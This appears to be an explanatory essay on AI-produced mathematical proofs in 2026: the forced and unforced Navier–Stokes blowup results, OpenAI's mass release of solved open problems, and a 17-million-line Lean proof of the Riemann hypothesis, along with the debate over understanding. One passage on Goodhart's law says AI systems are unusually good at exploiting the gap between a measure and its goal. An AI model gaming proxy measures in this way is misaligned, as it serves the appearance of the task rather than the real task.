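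Constantin and colleagues also found an obstacle to removing the force that doesn't involve the core. The fluid moves along the axis of OpenAI's vortex, but in part of the region outside the vortex it only circles the axis. If the force were analytic, as a zero force is, the velocity would be analytic too. The identity theorem would then make the axial speed zero on the axis as well, which contradicts the motion there. So anyone who wants to remove the force has to change the flow outside the vortex as well as in its core.

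A much simpler model shows how a vanishing force can still matter. A shell model replaces the fluid with a list of numbers, each giving the strength of the motion at one scale, and neighbouring scales interact. Constantin and colleagues cite Palasek's recent proof of blowup in such a model, with a smooth force that tends to zero, along with its derivatives, as the blowup approaches. The force cancels the friction on each scale until the growing motion reaches that scale. Palasek says that one can't drop the force in the range of the model that he associates with three dimensions, but he gives no proof and refers to forthcoming work by Looi. Although a shell model isn't a fluid, this example makes it hard to assume, as many experts apparently had, that a force is a minor detail.

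### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires the core to be exactly symmetric. Constantin and colleagues write that they don't know how to relax this to near symmetry, even if the departure from symmetry shrinks like a power of τ. That leaves open the most obvious repair, letting the pulses leak slightly into the core, as friction would make them do in an unforced fluid.

They do show that weak pulses wouldn't be enough to produce a singularity. If the part of the velocity that varies around the axis and its first three derivatives stay bounded, a flow within the stated limits remains regular, even when the force isn't analytic. Any unforced singularity with a vortex like OpenAI's would therefore need pulses that reach into the core and become infinitely strong or infinitely rough. The theorem might not apply to a singularity of a different shape.

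Howlett went further, writing that the result shows unequivocally that "if the force is removed, the blowup will disappear", and that it will never answer the problem mathematicians care about. The first claim is too strong. Suppose the force on OpenAI's fluid is removed a millionth of a time unit before the blowup. Viscosity makes the velocity analytic at once. The pulses outside the core aren't symmetric, so by the identity theorem the core can't remain exactly symmetric either. The resulting flow lacks one of the two features, and the theorem doesn't determine whether it blows up.

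"Never" is right about the theorem OpenAI proved, because that theorem is about forced fluids. It is too strong as a forecast about OpenAI's ideas, and Howlett himself allowed for "some completely new idea". On 8 September, Scientific American had written only that it wasn't clear whether anyone could extend the proof to the unforced equations. The later theorem rules out the direct extension, but it is still unclear whether the proof could be extended another way.

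Silvestre told Howlett that Constantin and colleagues had essentially proved that the forced formulation is different from the problem people wanted to solve. This is fair as a remark about methods, because a flow of OpenAI's type can prove C but can't refute A. But the theorem doesn't show that the two versions have different answers. It is compatible with some unforced fluid also breaking down, in which case the answers would be the same.

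Other accounts were wrong about the prize or about the equations. The Free Press Journal's *What Is The Navier-Stokes Problem* said that the Clay Institute's prize specifies the unforced version, although the official description offers both. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported a proof that the equations are "fatally flawed", which overstates a result about one specially designed force. OpenAI also opened its announcement by saying that the equations can develop a singularity in finite time, without mentioning a force there, and presented this as the answer to a question about 90 years old. That question, as most specialists understood it, was still open in September. The theorem of Constantin and colleagues ruled out one approach to it and does not conflict with the unforced proof that followed in November.

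## New questions drawn from the forced solution, September to November 2026

Other mathematicians besides Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol built on OpenAI's proof that autumn. They asked how special the force has to be, rewrote the proof so that people could follow it, and worked on related equations with no force. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a proof that a fluid with viscosity can blow up without a force, which answers what Silvestre had called the main question.

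### How special the force has to be

One complaint about OpenAI's theorem was that it relied on a very carefully designed force. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) made this precise in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* by asking how far an arbitrary smooth force is from the nearest one that makes the fluid break down.

The answer depends on how one measures the distance between two forces. Cao and colleagues subtract one force from the other and break the difference into waves. A wave of high frequency k has a weight of about k<sup>s</sup>, for a chosen index s. With s = 0, coarse and fine waves count equally. With s = 1/2, a wave that is 100 times finer counts ten times as much, and with a negative s it counts for less. They combine the weighted waves to get the size of the difference at each moment, then integrate that size over time to get the distance.

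For a fluid that starts at rest, the forces that cause breakdown by a chosen time T are *dense* exactly when s is below 1/2. Dense means that any permitted force can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount to give one that causes breakdown. The threshold is the same in the whole of space and in a periodic box. When s is below 1/2, the forces that cause breakdown are also dense for every other permitted initial velocity.

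The proof glues OpenAI's flow into another one:

1. Take any smooth flow together with its force. If it already breaks down by time T, nothing more is needed.
2. Shortly before T, clear a small ball by making the velocity zero inside it and leaving it unchanged a little further out. Simply multiplying the velocity by a function that falls to zero would spoil incompressibility. Cao and colleagues therefore write the velocity as the curl of another field and cut off that field, because a curl is always incompressible.
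3. Place a shrunken copy of OpenAI's flow in the cleared ball. OpenAI's flow is zero outside a bounded region, so it fits, and the two flows never overlap. The term in which the velocity multiplies itself therefore produces no products of one flow with the other.
4. The new force is the old one, plus the shrunken copy of OpenAI's force, plus a correction for clearing the ball.

The equations allow a flow to shrink in width by a factor ε if its duration shrinks by ε² and its speed grows by 1/ε. The table shows the effect on OpenAI's flow and force:

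| Quantity | Multiplied by | For ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | ε | 0.01 |
| Duration | ε² | 0.0001 |
| Speed | 1/ε | 100 |
| Kinetic energy | ε | 0.01 |
| Peak of the force | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |
| Size of the force, s = 0 | ε<sup>1/2</sup> | 0.1 |
| Size of the force, s = 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Size of the force, s = 1 | ε<sup>−1/2</sup> | 10 |

The last three rows follow from the others. At any moment, the square of the force is multiplied by ε<sup>−6</sup> and the volume it occupies by ε³, so the square root of its total over space is multiplied by ε<sup>−3/2</sup>. The waves are finer by a factor of 1/ε, which contributes a factor of ε<sup>−s</sup>, and the duration contributes ε². The product, ε<sup>1/2−s</sup>, tends to zero as the copy shrinks if s is below 1/2, and the correction for clearing the ball shrinks even faster.

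At s = 1/2, shrinking the copy no longer helps. Cao and colleagues use a separate estimate to show that no other construction would help either, because a fluid that starts at rest stays smooth if the force on it is small enough in this measure.

The threshold also depends on how the force is measured over time. Integrating the square of the force's size gives brief bursts more weight, and in the whole of space this lowers the threshold to −1/2. The forces that cause breakdown are then not dense even at s = 0, where fine waves get no extra weight.

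So the force need not be unusual in most of space and time. Whatever smooth force is stirring a fluid, an added push can make the fluid break down, and for s below 1/2 that push can be arbitrarily small. But the push is also extremely intense while it lasts. Inside the cleared ball, the fluid still follows OpenAI's design, with pulses that start at precise times, so the theorem only confines the contrivance to a tiny region and a short time.

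Density also doesn't imply that breakdown is typical. Fractions are dense among the real numbers, yet a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being a fraction. Density doesn't imply that a breakdown would survive a slight change in the force, either. And finding forces arbitrarily close to zero that cause breakdown doesn't solve the unforced problem, since a fluid that starts at rest stays at rest forever when the force is exactly zero.

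Cao and colleagues used OpenAI's theorem without needing to know how the vortex works. Their gluing requires the flow, and with it the force, to vanish outside a bounded region, so the force can't be analytic. Constantin and colleagues had shown that this type of blowup requires a non-analytic force. The gluing follows earlier work by Enciso, Peñafiel-Tomás and Peralta-Salas on fluids without viscosity.

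### A proof for people to read

Changing the construction required understanding it, and the Lean proof helped only a little with that. In October, Hansen (2026) argued in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. If Hansen is right, the theorem still stands, because the kernel checks the Lean proof against the Lean statement. But the Lean check would not be evidence that the written argument, which readers can learn from, is correct.

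Hansen also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no program can solve in every case. The result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't show that any particular proof can't be translated faithfully.

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren worked through the written argument and published their own "readable and accessible" account of it in two parts, in September and November. The account is about 280 pages long. They call OpenAI's work a major advance and claim no original mathematical contribution.

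Part I constructs the collapsing vortex, and Part II adds the pulses. Lei and Ren begin Part II by listing the properties the vortex must have, so a reader can study the pulses without first reading roughly 180 pages about the vortex.

This division makes it easier to see why the vortex needs such a particular shape. The pulses can carry angular momentum from one radius to another, but they can't create any. Suppose G(r) is the push around the axis that is missing at radius r. Apart from its sign, the transport T(r) that supplies it satisfies

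r²T(r) = ∫₀<sup>r</sup> s²G(s) ds.

The pulses are confined to a ring, so T has to be zero beyond the ring's outer edge. This is possible only if the integral over all radii is zero at every height, meaning that the missing pushes balance. A similar condition holds for vertical momentum. Part I expresses the global requirements on the vortex through five integrals and adjusts the flow until all five have the right values.

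The pulses also have to grow. Lei and Ren define a number κ that compares how sharply the velocity changes with radius to how fast the fluid rotates, and the construction requires κ to be above 2 throughout the ring. They note that, for a simplified column of fluid, this is equivalent to a condition that Leibovich and Stewartson had already shown to be sufficient for instability. In physical terms, the requirement is that the vortex be unstable to small disturbances.

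The calculation of κ is hardest to follow near the axis, where the original argument solves nonlinear equations for the core. Lei and Ren introduce a simpler, linear model there that shows how to choose the flow on the axis. In the model, κ is above 3 at the edge of the core. They then compare the model with the full equations to show that the true value of κ there is at least 5/2, which is far enough above 2.

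Lei and Ren also simplify some later steps. They match the pulses to all of the missing transport at once, whereas OpenAI first matches them to the largest part of it. In each cycle of corrections, they also reconstruct the axisymmetric part of the pressure only once, after they finish changing the velocity.

Tao noted on 8 September that the fine waves in the layered constructions have barely any effect on the coarse ones. OpenAI's pulses do push on the larger vortex. In that respect they resemble the rapid oscillations that a technique called convex integration adds to a flow so that their average effect supplies a missing push. Mathematicians can choose the usual oscillations quite freely, but the vortex determines how OpenAI's pulses grow and in which directions they can carry momentum.

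### Fluids without friction

Without a force to introduce each layer and absorb the remaining errors, every layer has to be present from the start, and the solver has to correct the errors exactly. This is easier without viscosity, which would weaken a fine layer before it takes effect. OpenAI had already done this for the Euler equations in early September.

In October, Fan Zheng, who had worked with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa on weakened viscosity, proved blowup for the porous-media equation without the force. In this two-dimensional model, heavier fluid sinks and lighter fluid rises, while the pressure keeps the flow incompressible. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (Zheng, 2026) constructs a density that starts smooth but whose gradient becomes infinite at one point in finite time. The density itself approaches a continuous limit.

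Each layer starts as a tiny ripple in the initial density. It has to grow enormously when its turn comes, but it must not disturb the fluid before then. Zheng controls this with an identity for the size g of the layer's gradient:

(log g)′ = −(curvature of the pressure at right angles to the direction in which the layer varies)

Zheng arranges the flow so that this curvature is never more than 1. The gradient of a layer can then grow very fast, but it can't shrink faster than e<sup>−t</sup>, which limits how large it can have been earlier. Suppose a layer has to reach a gradient of 1,000, and the flow amplifies it by a factor of e<sup>20</sup>, about 485 million, in its final stage. Its gradient at the start of that stage is about 0.000002. One time unit earlier, it can have been at most e times as large, or less than 0.000006, so the layer is harmless before the final stage.

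The errors need a different treatment. Zheng first makes a finite number of corrections, then solves for the remaining error exactly. Some of the corrections change the average density around a layer. These must also be included in the initial density, because a smooth unforced solution is determined by its initial state. To find these initial values, Zheng prescribes a condition at the end of the stage and solves backwards in time.

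The layers in this proof come from the forced programme of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu had extended. Zheng acknowledges that the idea of choosing the initial data in this way and then correcting the residual exactly comes from the unforced Euler construction. The proof therefore took methods from forced work, but from the layered programme rather than from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem.

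By 20 November there was also a readable proof for Euler, written by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu with heavy use of AI and formalized in Lean. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) announced this proof and two other results in order of how well people had digested them so far, with this one first. OpenAI had answered the question more than two months earlier. Both proofs relied on AI, but more work had gone into making the later one readable for humans.

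### Navier–Stokes without a force

The second item on Tao's list was a proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster that solutions of the unforced Navier–Stokes equations in three dimensions can blow up. If the initial velocity satisfies Fefferman's conditions, such a blowup in all of space refutes A and proves C again, this time with zero force. In a periodic box, it refutes B and proves D again, also with zero force.

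The proof follows a route that specialists had expected to work. The first step is to find, by computer, a flow that is approximately *discretely self-similar*. Unlike a flow that is self-similar in the classical sense, it can change shape as it shrinks, provided that it returns to the same shape at regular steps in scale. With a factor of 2, for example, the flow looks the same when a quarter of the remaining time is left, except that it is half as wide and twice as fast:

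u(x, τ/4) = 2u(2x, τ),

where x is the position relative to the blowup point and τ is the time remaining. On a clock that ticks once for each such step, the rescaled flow is periodic.

The freedom to change shape matters because the theorems against unforced self-similar blowup are about flows with one fixed shape. Lei and Ren credit these theorems to Nečas, Růžička and Šverák and to Tsai. In a discretely self-similar flow, all dimensions shrink by the same factor at each step, whereas the height of OpenAI's vortex shrinks slightly more slowly than its radius.

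A numerical solution always leaves an error in the equations. Treating that error as a force wouldn't help, even in a proof of C, because the error recurs at every smaller scale and would become infinite.

The second step is therefore to prove that an exact solution lies near the approximate one. The square root of 2 illustrates how such a proof can work:

1. Start with the approximation 1.4. Its square is 1.96, so the error is −0.04.
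2. Define a correction rule that replaces x by x − (x² − 2)/2.8. If the rule leaves some number unchanged, the square of that number is exactly 2.
3. Check that the rule sends every number between 1.38 and 1.42 to another number in the same range, and that it brings any two of them at least 60 times closer together.
4. Applying the rule again and again then squeezes the whole range towards a single number, which the rule leaves unchanged. An exact root therefore exists between 1.38 and 1.42, although nobody has computed all its digits.

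For a fluid, the unknown is a changing velocity field instead of one number, and the correction rule requires solving a linear equation for small disturbances of the approximate flow. The proof must show that the initial error is small enough compared with how much those disturbances can grow.

Interval arithmetic keeps the computer's rounding errors from undermining such estimates by storing a range for each quantity. If a number lies between 1.414 and 1.415, its square lies between 1.999396 and 2.002225, and any further rounding widens the range. Buckmaster was promoting this combination of numerical profiles and certified error bounds before OpenAI's effort began. The abstract of a talk he gave in July, which theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted on the social network Mastodon, describes how high-precision numerical solutions can be the starting point for rigorous proofs of self-similar blowup.

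Finding a good approximation can leave most of the work to do. On 8 September Tao drew attention to a candidate for unforced Euler blowup that Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar had found with a neural network trained to satisfy the equations. The candidate appeared stable in numerical tests, but they had not rigorously proved that it was, and Tao warned that a proof might take enormous computational and theoretical effort. Alpöge and Buckmaster completed the corresponding step for Navier–Stokes about ten weeks later, with heavy use of AI.

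They also supplied a Lean formalization. Tao said the paper was technically human-readable and its general strategy broadly clear, but he thought it needed more work to become a professionally written proof.

Buckmaster's public repository, *tristanbuckmaster/navier-stokes*, contains the proof and its formalization. It is unclear whether all the numerical data have been released, and Tao's announcement mentions only the proof and the Lean files. Missing data would matter less for correctness here than in an ordinary computer-assisted proof, because a complete Lean proof must contain or recompute every number it depends on. But someone who wants to repeat the search, improve the approximate flow or look for a similar one in another equation would also need the data and programs used to produce the original.

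The result came out on the same Friday that Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and it received much less attention than OpenAI's result. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it stronger than the September proof and thinks it would have been huge news on another day.

### What the unforced proofs owed to the forced one

Work on the porous-media equation went roughly from the forced problem to the unforced one, since Zheng started from the forced layers. But OpenAI solved the unforced Euler problem before the forced Navier–Stokes problem, so any influence between those two proofs ran from the unforced result to the forced one.

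The two Navier–Stokes proofs show little sign of a shared method. Both begin with a collapsing flow that nearly satisfies the equations, but OpenAI corrects its flow until the remainder can serve as a smooth force, while Alpöge and Buckmaster look for an exact solution near a numerical one. Buckmaster described that strategy in July, and Tao, on the morning of OpenAI's announcement, called the search for such a flow the more "mainstream" approach. Tao mentions no ingredient from OpenAI's vortex in his description of the November proof.

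The forced proof made the question more precise because it prompted a theorem by Constantin and colleagues, which showed what had to change in OpenAI's vortex for anyone hoping to adapt it. There is no evidence that Alpöge and Buckmaster needed this theorem, since they were taking a different approach.

Competition is harder to assess. Interest in the problem was already strong when *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) appeared on 11 June, nearly three months before OpenAI's agents started on the problem. In September, according to Tao, outside events made Alpöge and Buckmaster release their forced results far earlier than planned. They produced the unforced proof ten weeks later. OpenAI's announcement may have made them hurry, but they already had the expertise, a strategy and access to strong models, so they might have finished at about the same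 time anyway.

The forced theorem is less important as an answer now that an unforced proof exists, and even the density theorem may no longer depend on it. If the November flow stays smooth away from its singular point, one could cut it off at some distance from that point, use a smooth force to start it from rest and confine it, and glue it into other flows, as Cao and colleagues did with OpenAI's flow. The force would then be zero near the singular point just before the blowup, so only the preparation of the flow would be contrived. The pulse mechanism is still not redundant, because it is a separate way for a fluid to sustain a collapse.

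Howlett had predicted in September that OpenAI's result would never answer the question mathematicians cared about, and the answer did come from a different proof. It also confirmed some specialists' expectation that a fluid would behave the same way with or without a force, at least on whether blowup is possible. They could not have learned this from the forced theorem.

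## Answers without understanding, October to December 2026

While specialists were still debating the force in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, AI systems settled many famous problems whose statements nobody disputed. Critics could no longer say the systems had answered the wrong question, and objected instead that hardly anyone understood the answers. Some argued that a result isn't an advance until more people understand it.

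### The release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of open problems at once. Quanta Magazine counted 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. (Counts of individual proofs are higher, at more than 700.)

One problem concerned Thompson's group F. Its elements are the ways of stretching the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself in finitely many straight pieces, where every slope is a power of 2 and every break falls at a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether F is *amenable*, which roughly means that it contains finite sets that hardly change when their members are multiplied by a given element. The whole numbers have this property under addition, because adding 1 to each number from 1 to 1,000 gives 2 to 1,001, which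 is almost the same set. OpenAI proved that F is not amenable. The question has no parameters to choose and no side conditions that its wording could omit, so it leaves no room for a trivial solution like a = n.

Two days later, Proofs and Prompts published signed first impressions from mathematicians in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Roman Sauer recognized his own trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it. OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be less alike both drew on those papers. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and concluded that mathematicians should not retreat to whatever still looks like a purely human skill.

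Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the solved problems, was angry. He wrote that open problems are a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that they give the subject its structure and long-term goals. He expected checking and digesting the proofs to take months, and the quality of the writing varied wildly. OpenAI had not disclosed how it chose the problems or how often it had failed. Nicholas Williams was milder, granting that mathematicians had learned many new facts, but he thought the end goal must always be human understanding.

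Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory, on the list. He noticed that some people were still saying the problems solved in their own fields weren't so important, a stage he felt he had passed. Calling the problems unimportant had been a fair reply to some of the Erdős results, but it is hard to believe that a whole field's main problems are unimportant.

Pagel (2026) writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that just under half of the results OpenAI released during the year came with Lean proofs. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading all the Lean files and finding them internally consistent, without understanding any of them. For the results without Lean proofs, someone has to follow the argument just to know that it is correct.

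### Seventeen million lines

The sharpest case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

The sum converges when the real part of the complex number s is above 1, and a standard procedure extends the function to every other s except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

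These zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. The integral ∫ dt/log t estimates the number of primes up to x, and the hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √x. There are 455,052,511 primes up to ten billion. The estimate is too high by about 3,100, which is well below √x, or 100,000.

Alpöge posted a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines. The code also proves the same statement for a family of related functions, which describe primes that follow a pattern, such as ending in 7. Unlike most of OpenAI's October results, the proof took months of repeated work with Claude, guided by an expert. Even so, Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by McBurnett).

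He released no written proof and said that one would run to more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this number was a joke, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). The real write-up has about 60,000 pages, and he suspects most of them are unnecessary.

This time nobody could blame the wording, because the formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both statement and proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and looked forward to work explaining the new ideas. Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

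### What readers have extracted so far

People could recover the outline quickly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online atlas, divides the argument into three stages, which use a sum G(x) that compares the primes up to x with their expected distribution. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G(x), and the wave's height grows like x<sup>β</sup>, where β is the real part of the zero. If the hypothesis is true, the waves together keep G(x) within about 0.046√x of a fixed number.

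1. Arithmetic supplies a ceiling. For certain positive combinations of sums like G, the total stays below x<sup>1/2+9ε</sup> for every x from Y to Y<sup>3/2</sup>, where ε is as small as one likes and Y can be arbitrarily large. If Y is 10,000, for example, the stretch ends at 1,000,000.
2. Analysis turns the ceiling into a fact about zeros. A zero with real part 0.9 would add a wave that eventually rises far above the ceiling. An upper limit is enough because the wave swings both ways, and since the combination is positive, the zero's contributions can't cancel one another. The same reasoning excludes every real part above 1/2.
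3. Symmetry does the rest. If s is one of these zeros, so is 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner with real part 0.7, which the second stage has excluded.

The first stage is the difficult one. It uses chains of about √x *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, along with other tools of modern number theory. After a very early look, Tao thought the proof used the full power of the Langlands program, which links such functions to the solutions of equations.

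Readable accounts have not yet reached that stage. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a 265-page guide that he drafted in two days with the help of three AI systems. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen numbered assumptions but proves none of them. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a much shorter derivation that needs the sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, but it also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

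Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news article, that only one of the original code files contained any comments. The final argument takes up 6.6 percent of the code, and the rest builds the tools for it. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an interactive map of the files, marks where each step of Alpöge's account seems to be and grades the evidence for each location, because finding the steps takes some guesswork. Volunteers who deleted unused code found that they could remove at most about 8 percent, and their trimmed version never compiled.

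Rewriting worked far better. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, posted a proof of exactly the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, and a longer edition of about 300,000 lines with explanations for readers. The short edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks. Jay estimates that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but that estimate uses the figure of 250,000 pages from Alpöge's joke. Using 60,000 pages instead gives about 310, which is probably too low, because code written to be short packs more into each line. Much of the original proof's length therefore came from how Alpöge and Claude had worked, and doesn't show that the theorem needs a proof nobody can read.

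### Why a solved problem may not be an advance

The American geometer William Thurston made the classic case against such results in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. His test of success, which Tao (2026) quotes in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, is whether mathematicians' work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

Thurston had a personal reason for this view. As a young man he rapidly proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years people were leaving the field, and mathematicians advised one another to stay out because Thurston was cleaning it out. He thought interesting questions remained. He came to believe that he had given people answers when they mostly wanted understanding, and in his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put much more effort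 into passing on ways of thinking. The field had suffered even though the answers were correct and a human had found them, and Wilton has a similar fear about October, on a larger scale.

In September, Tao introduced the forced fluid results that Alpöge and Buckmaster had just released, and wrote that solving problems is "only a proxy goal" for understanding. He added that without understanding, even the Navier–Stokes problem matters far less to mathematics than the popular media sometimes suggest. In his August essay, he explains that mathematicians want to solve problems, build theories, train students and add to a shared body of knowledge. Progress on one of these goals used to bring progress on the others, usually, so counting solved problems was a tolerable measure of them all. Tao expects this to break down under Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once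 people make it a target. AI companies have a financial reason to aim at the measure, and their systems are unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it stands for.

Tao divides the work on a result into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the textbooks in its most natural form. The last stage gives a theorem its "right proof rather than its first proof", and he considers it the most valuable. Alpöge's proof had completed the first two stages by 21 November, and the guides by Rubinstein and Holtz belong to the third. Tao thinks even the third stage takes more than fluent writing, because a text that makes the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones doesn't show readers where to slow down.

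Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, thinks mathematicians are partly to blame for this because they gave the best jobs to whoever proved the hardest theorems and gave no credit for definitions. He cites his own career as evidence. The theorem he ranks as his second best took only a few pages to prove once he had the right concepts. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a language that made it easy to express. He then used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and that result made his reputation. If Bessis is right, AI threatens the rewards mathematicians depend on more than it threatens the thinking that makes theorems valuable.

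De Toffoli and Duede go furthest in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by questioning the word "proof" itself. They argue that a proof has to be shareable and intelligible, and should give people insight. For most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. A proof also gives each reader a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle the reader can check it alone. Published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, but mathematicians can find and repair these in public because they understand the proofs.

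### What an unread proof is good for

Other mathematicians can use a theorem without knowing why it is true. Pagel points out that for about a hundred years, people have been proving theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Those theorems now hold without the assumption.

Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is an example. It tries one small number after another as a possible witness that n is not prime. If the hypothesis holds for the related functions that Alpöge's proof covers, every odd composite n has a witness no larger than 2(log n)². A 100-digit number then needs at most about 106,000 trials, whereas searching for a divisor could take around 10<sup>50</sup>. Miller's guarantee became unconditional in November, and programmers can rely on it without knowing anything about theta lifts.

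The practical gain is small, because a method from 2002 can already test fairly quickly whether a number is prime, without relying on any unproven hypothesis. Pagel calls the truth of the Riemann hypothesis almost the least interesting thing about the proof, since hardly anyone had doubted it and computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros. An unexpected answer can be more useful, even if nobody has read the proof. The Borel conjecture holds that the fundamental group completely determines certain closed spaces. Wu's list includes a counterexample in four dimensions, so mathematicians can stop trying to prove the conjecture in that case.

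Understanding can also come later, from someone else. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the example of Niels Henrik Abel's original proof that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians have essentially forgotten that proof, while Évariste Galois's way of thinking about such equations transformed algebra. But people could read Abel's proof, so the example doesn't show that anyone can learn much from 17 million lines of code. Sernau's shortened version, which took only five days, is better evidence on that point. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, compares the traditional mathematician to an astronomer who is also the telescope. If AI becomes the telescope, studying its proofs for ideas becomes a kind of observation.

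This depends on people choosing to do the reading. Bessis once announced his best theorem in a remark on a slide, without a proof, and hoped that a younger mathematician would develop it. He now thinks that claiming the result destroyed everyone else's incentive to write it up. The Riemann hypothesis is too famous to be neglected in this way, but a less famous theorem among the hundreds released in October could easily be.

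Sauer's reaction is the strongest argument against the idea that these proofs contain only answers. He knew the technique well enough to judge its use in unfamiliar places, and he was impressed. This was one expert's first impression of two solutions, so it is weak evidence about the other results. But it shows that a proof can contain good ideas before many people have understood it, so calling the whole release empty would be premature.

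### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

De Toffoli and Duede accurately describe what mathematicians hope to get from a proof and have usually got. But as a definition of "proof", their account doesn't match how mathematicians use the word.

Mathematicians faced a similar case in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than a person could. They later accepted the theorem as proved. Thurston, the main source on the importance of understanding, wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about correctness. People wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. Formal proofs have since confirmed the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, as Naru News' *What is a formal proof?* (2026) recounts.

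The intelligibility requirement is also hard to apply. If one person has to understand the whole argument, the requirement excludes the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians relied on for decades. If a community only has to understand the argument piece by piece, Alpöge's proof could come to qualify as readers work through it, even though its logic would not change.

Lean proofs do well on one of De Toffoli and Duede's own criteria. Rubinstein published his scripts, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check without relying on Alpöge's word, and people can choose among checkers written by different programmers in different languages. They still have to trust the software, and they learn from a successful run that the theorem is true, but not why.

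On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford happened to post a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within about eight hours. The draft was written for people to read, but that didn't make it correct. The Lean communities, meanwhile, had full confidence in the proof Alpöge released, though no person had read it through.

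A purely formal definition doesn't describe practice either. As Nesterov observed of Hilbert's version, nobody submits articles in that form. Mathematicians have called both kinds of argument proofs because the two usually occurred together, and AI has made it common to have one without the other. De Toffoli and Duede themselves write of articulating a new ideal for proofs, which is a proposal to change the standard. The proposal is reasonable, but it does not make the Riemann hypothesis any less proved. Their objection is stronger against the claim that the proof has already advanced mathematics in the way people expected a proof to.

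### A faithful statement that misses its purpose

The earlier problems could be fixed by changing their wording. Adding "smaller than n" fixed the small question about factors, and adding an upper bound on a and b fixed Problem 728. No such change would help with the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib's statement already matches the intended question exactly. Mathematicians also wanted the insight that a solution would bring, and a statement can't guarantee that, since Lean accepts any valid proof of it.

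One could try to write the explanation into the problem statement. An old idea, usually credited to David Hilbert and George Pólya, is that the zeros have real part 1/2 because they come from some natural system, as the notes of a drum come from its shape. If we write each zero as 1/2 + it, the task is to find a *self-adjoint operator*, a kind of infinite matrix whose characteristic values are always real, that has exactly the numbers t as its characteristic values. Finding one would prove the hypothesis and, people hoped, explain it.

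But now that the hypothesis is proved, the task as worded has a trivial solution. The numbers t are all real, so one can put them on the diagonal of an infinite matrix and put 0 everywhere else. This matrix is self-adjoint and has the right characteristic values, but constructing it explains nothing. The intended task was to find an operator that arises naturally, without being built from the zeros of the zeta function, and nobody has a precise definition of "naturally".

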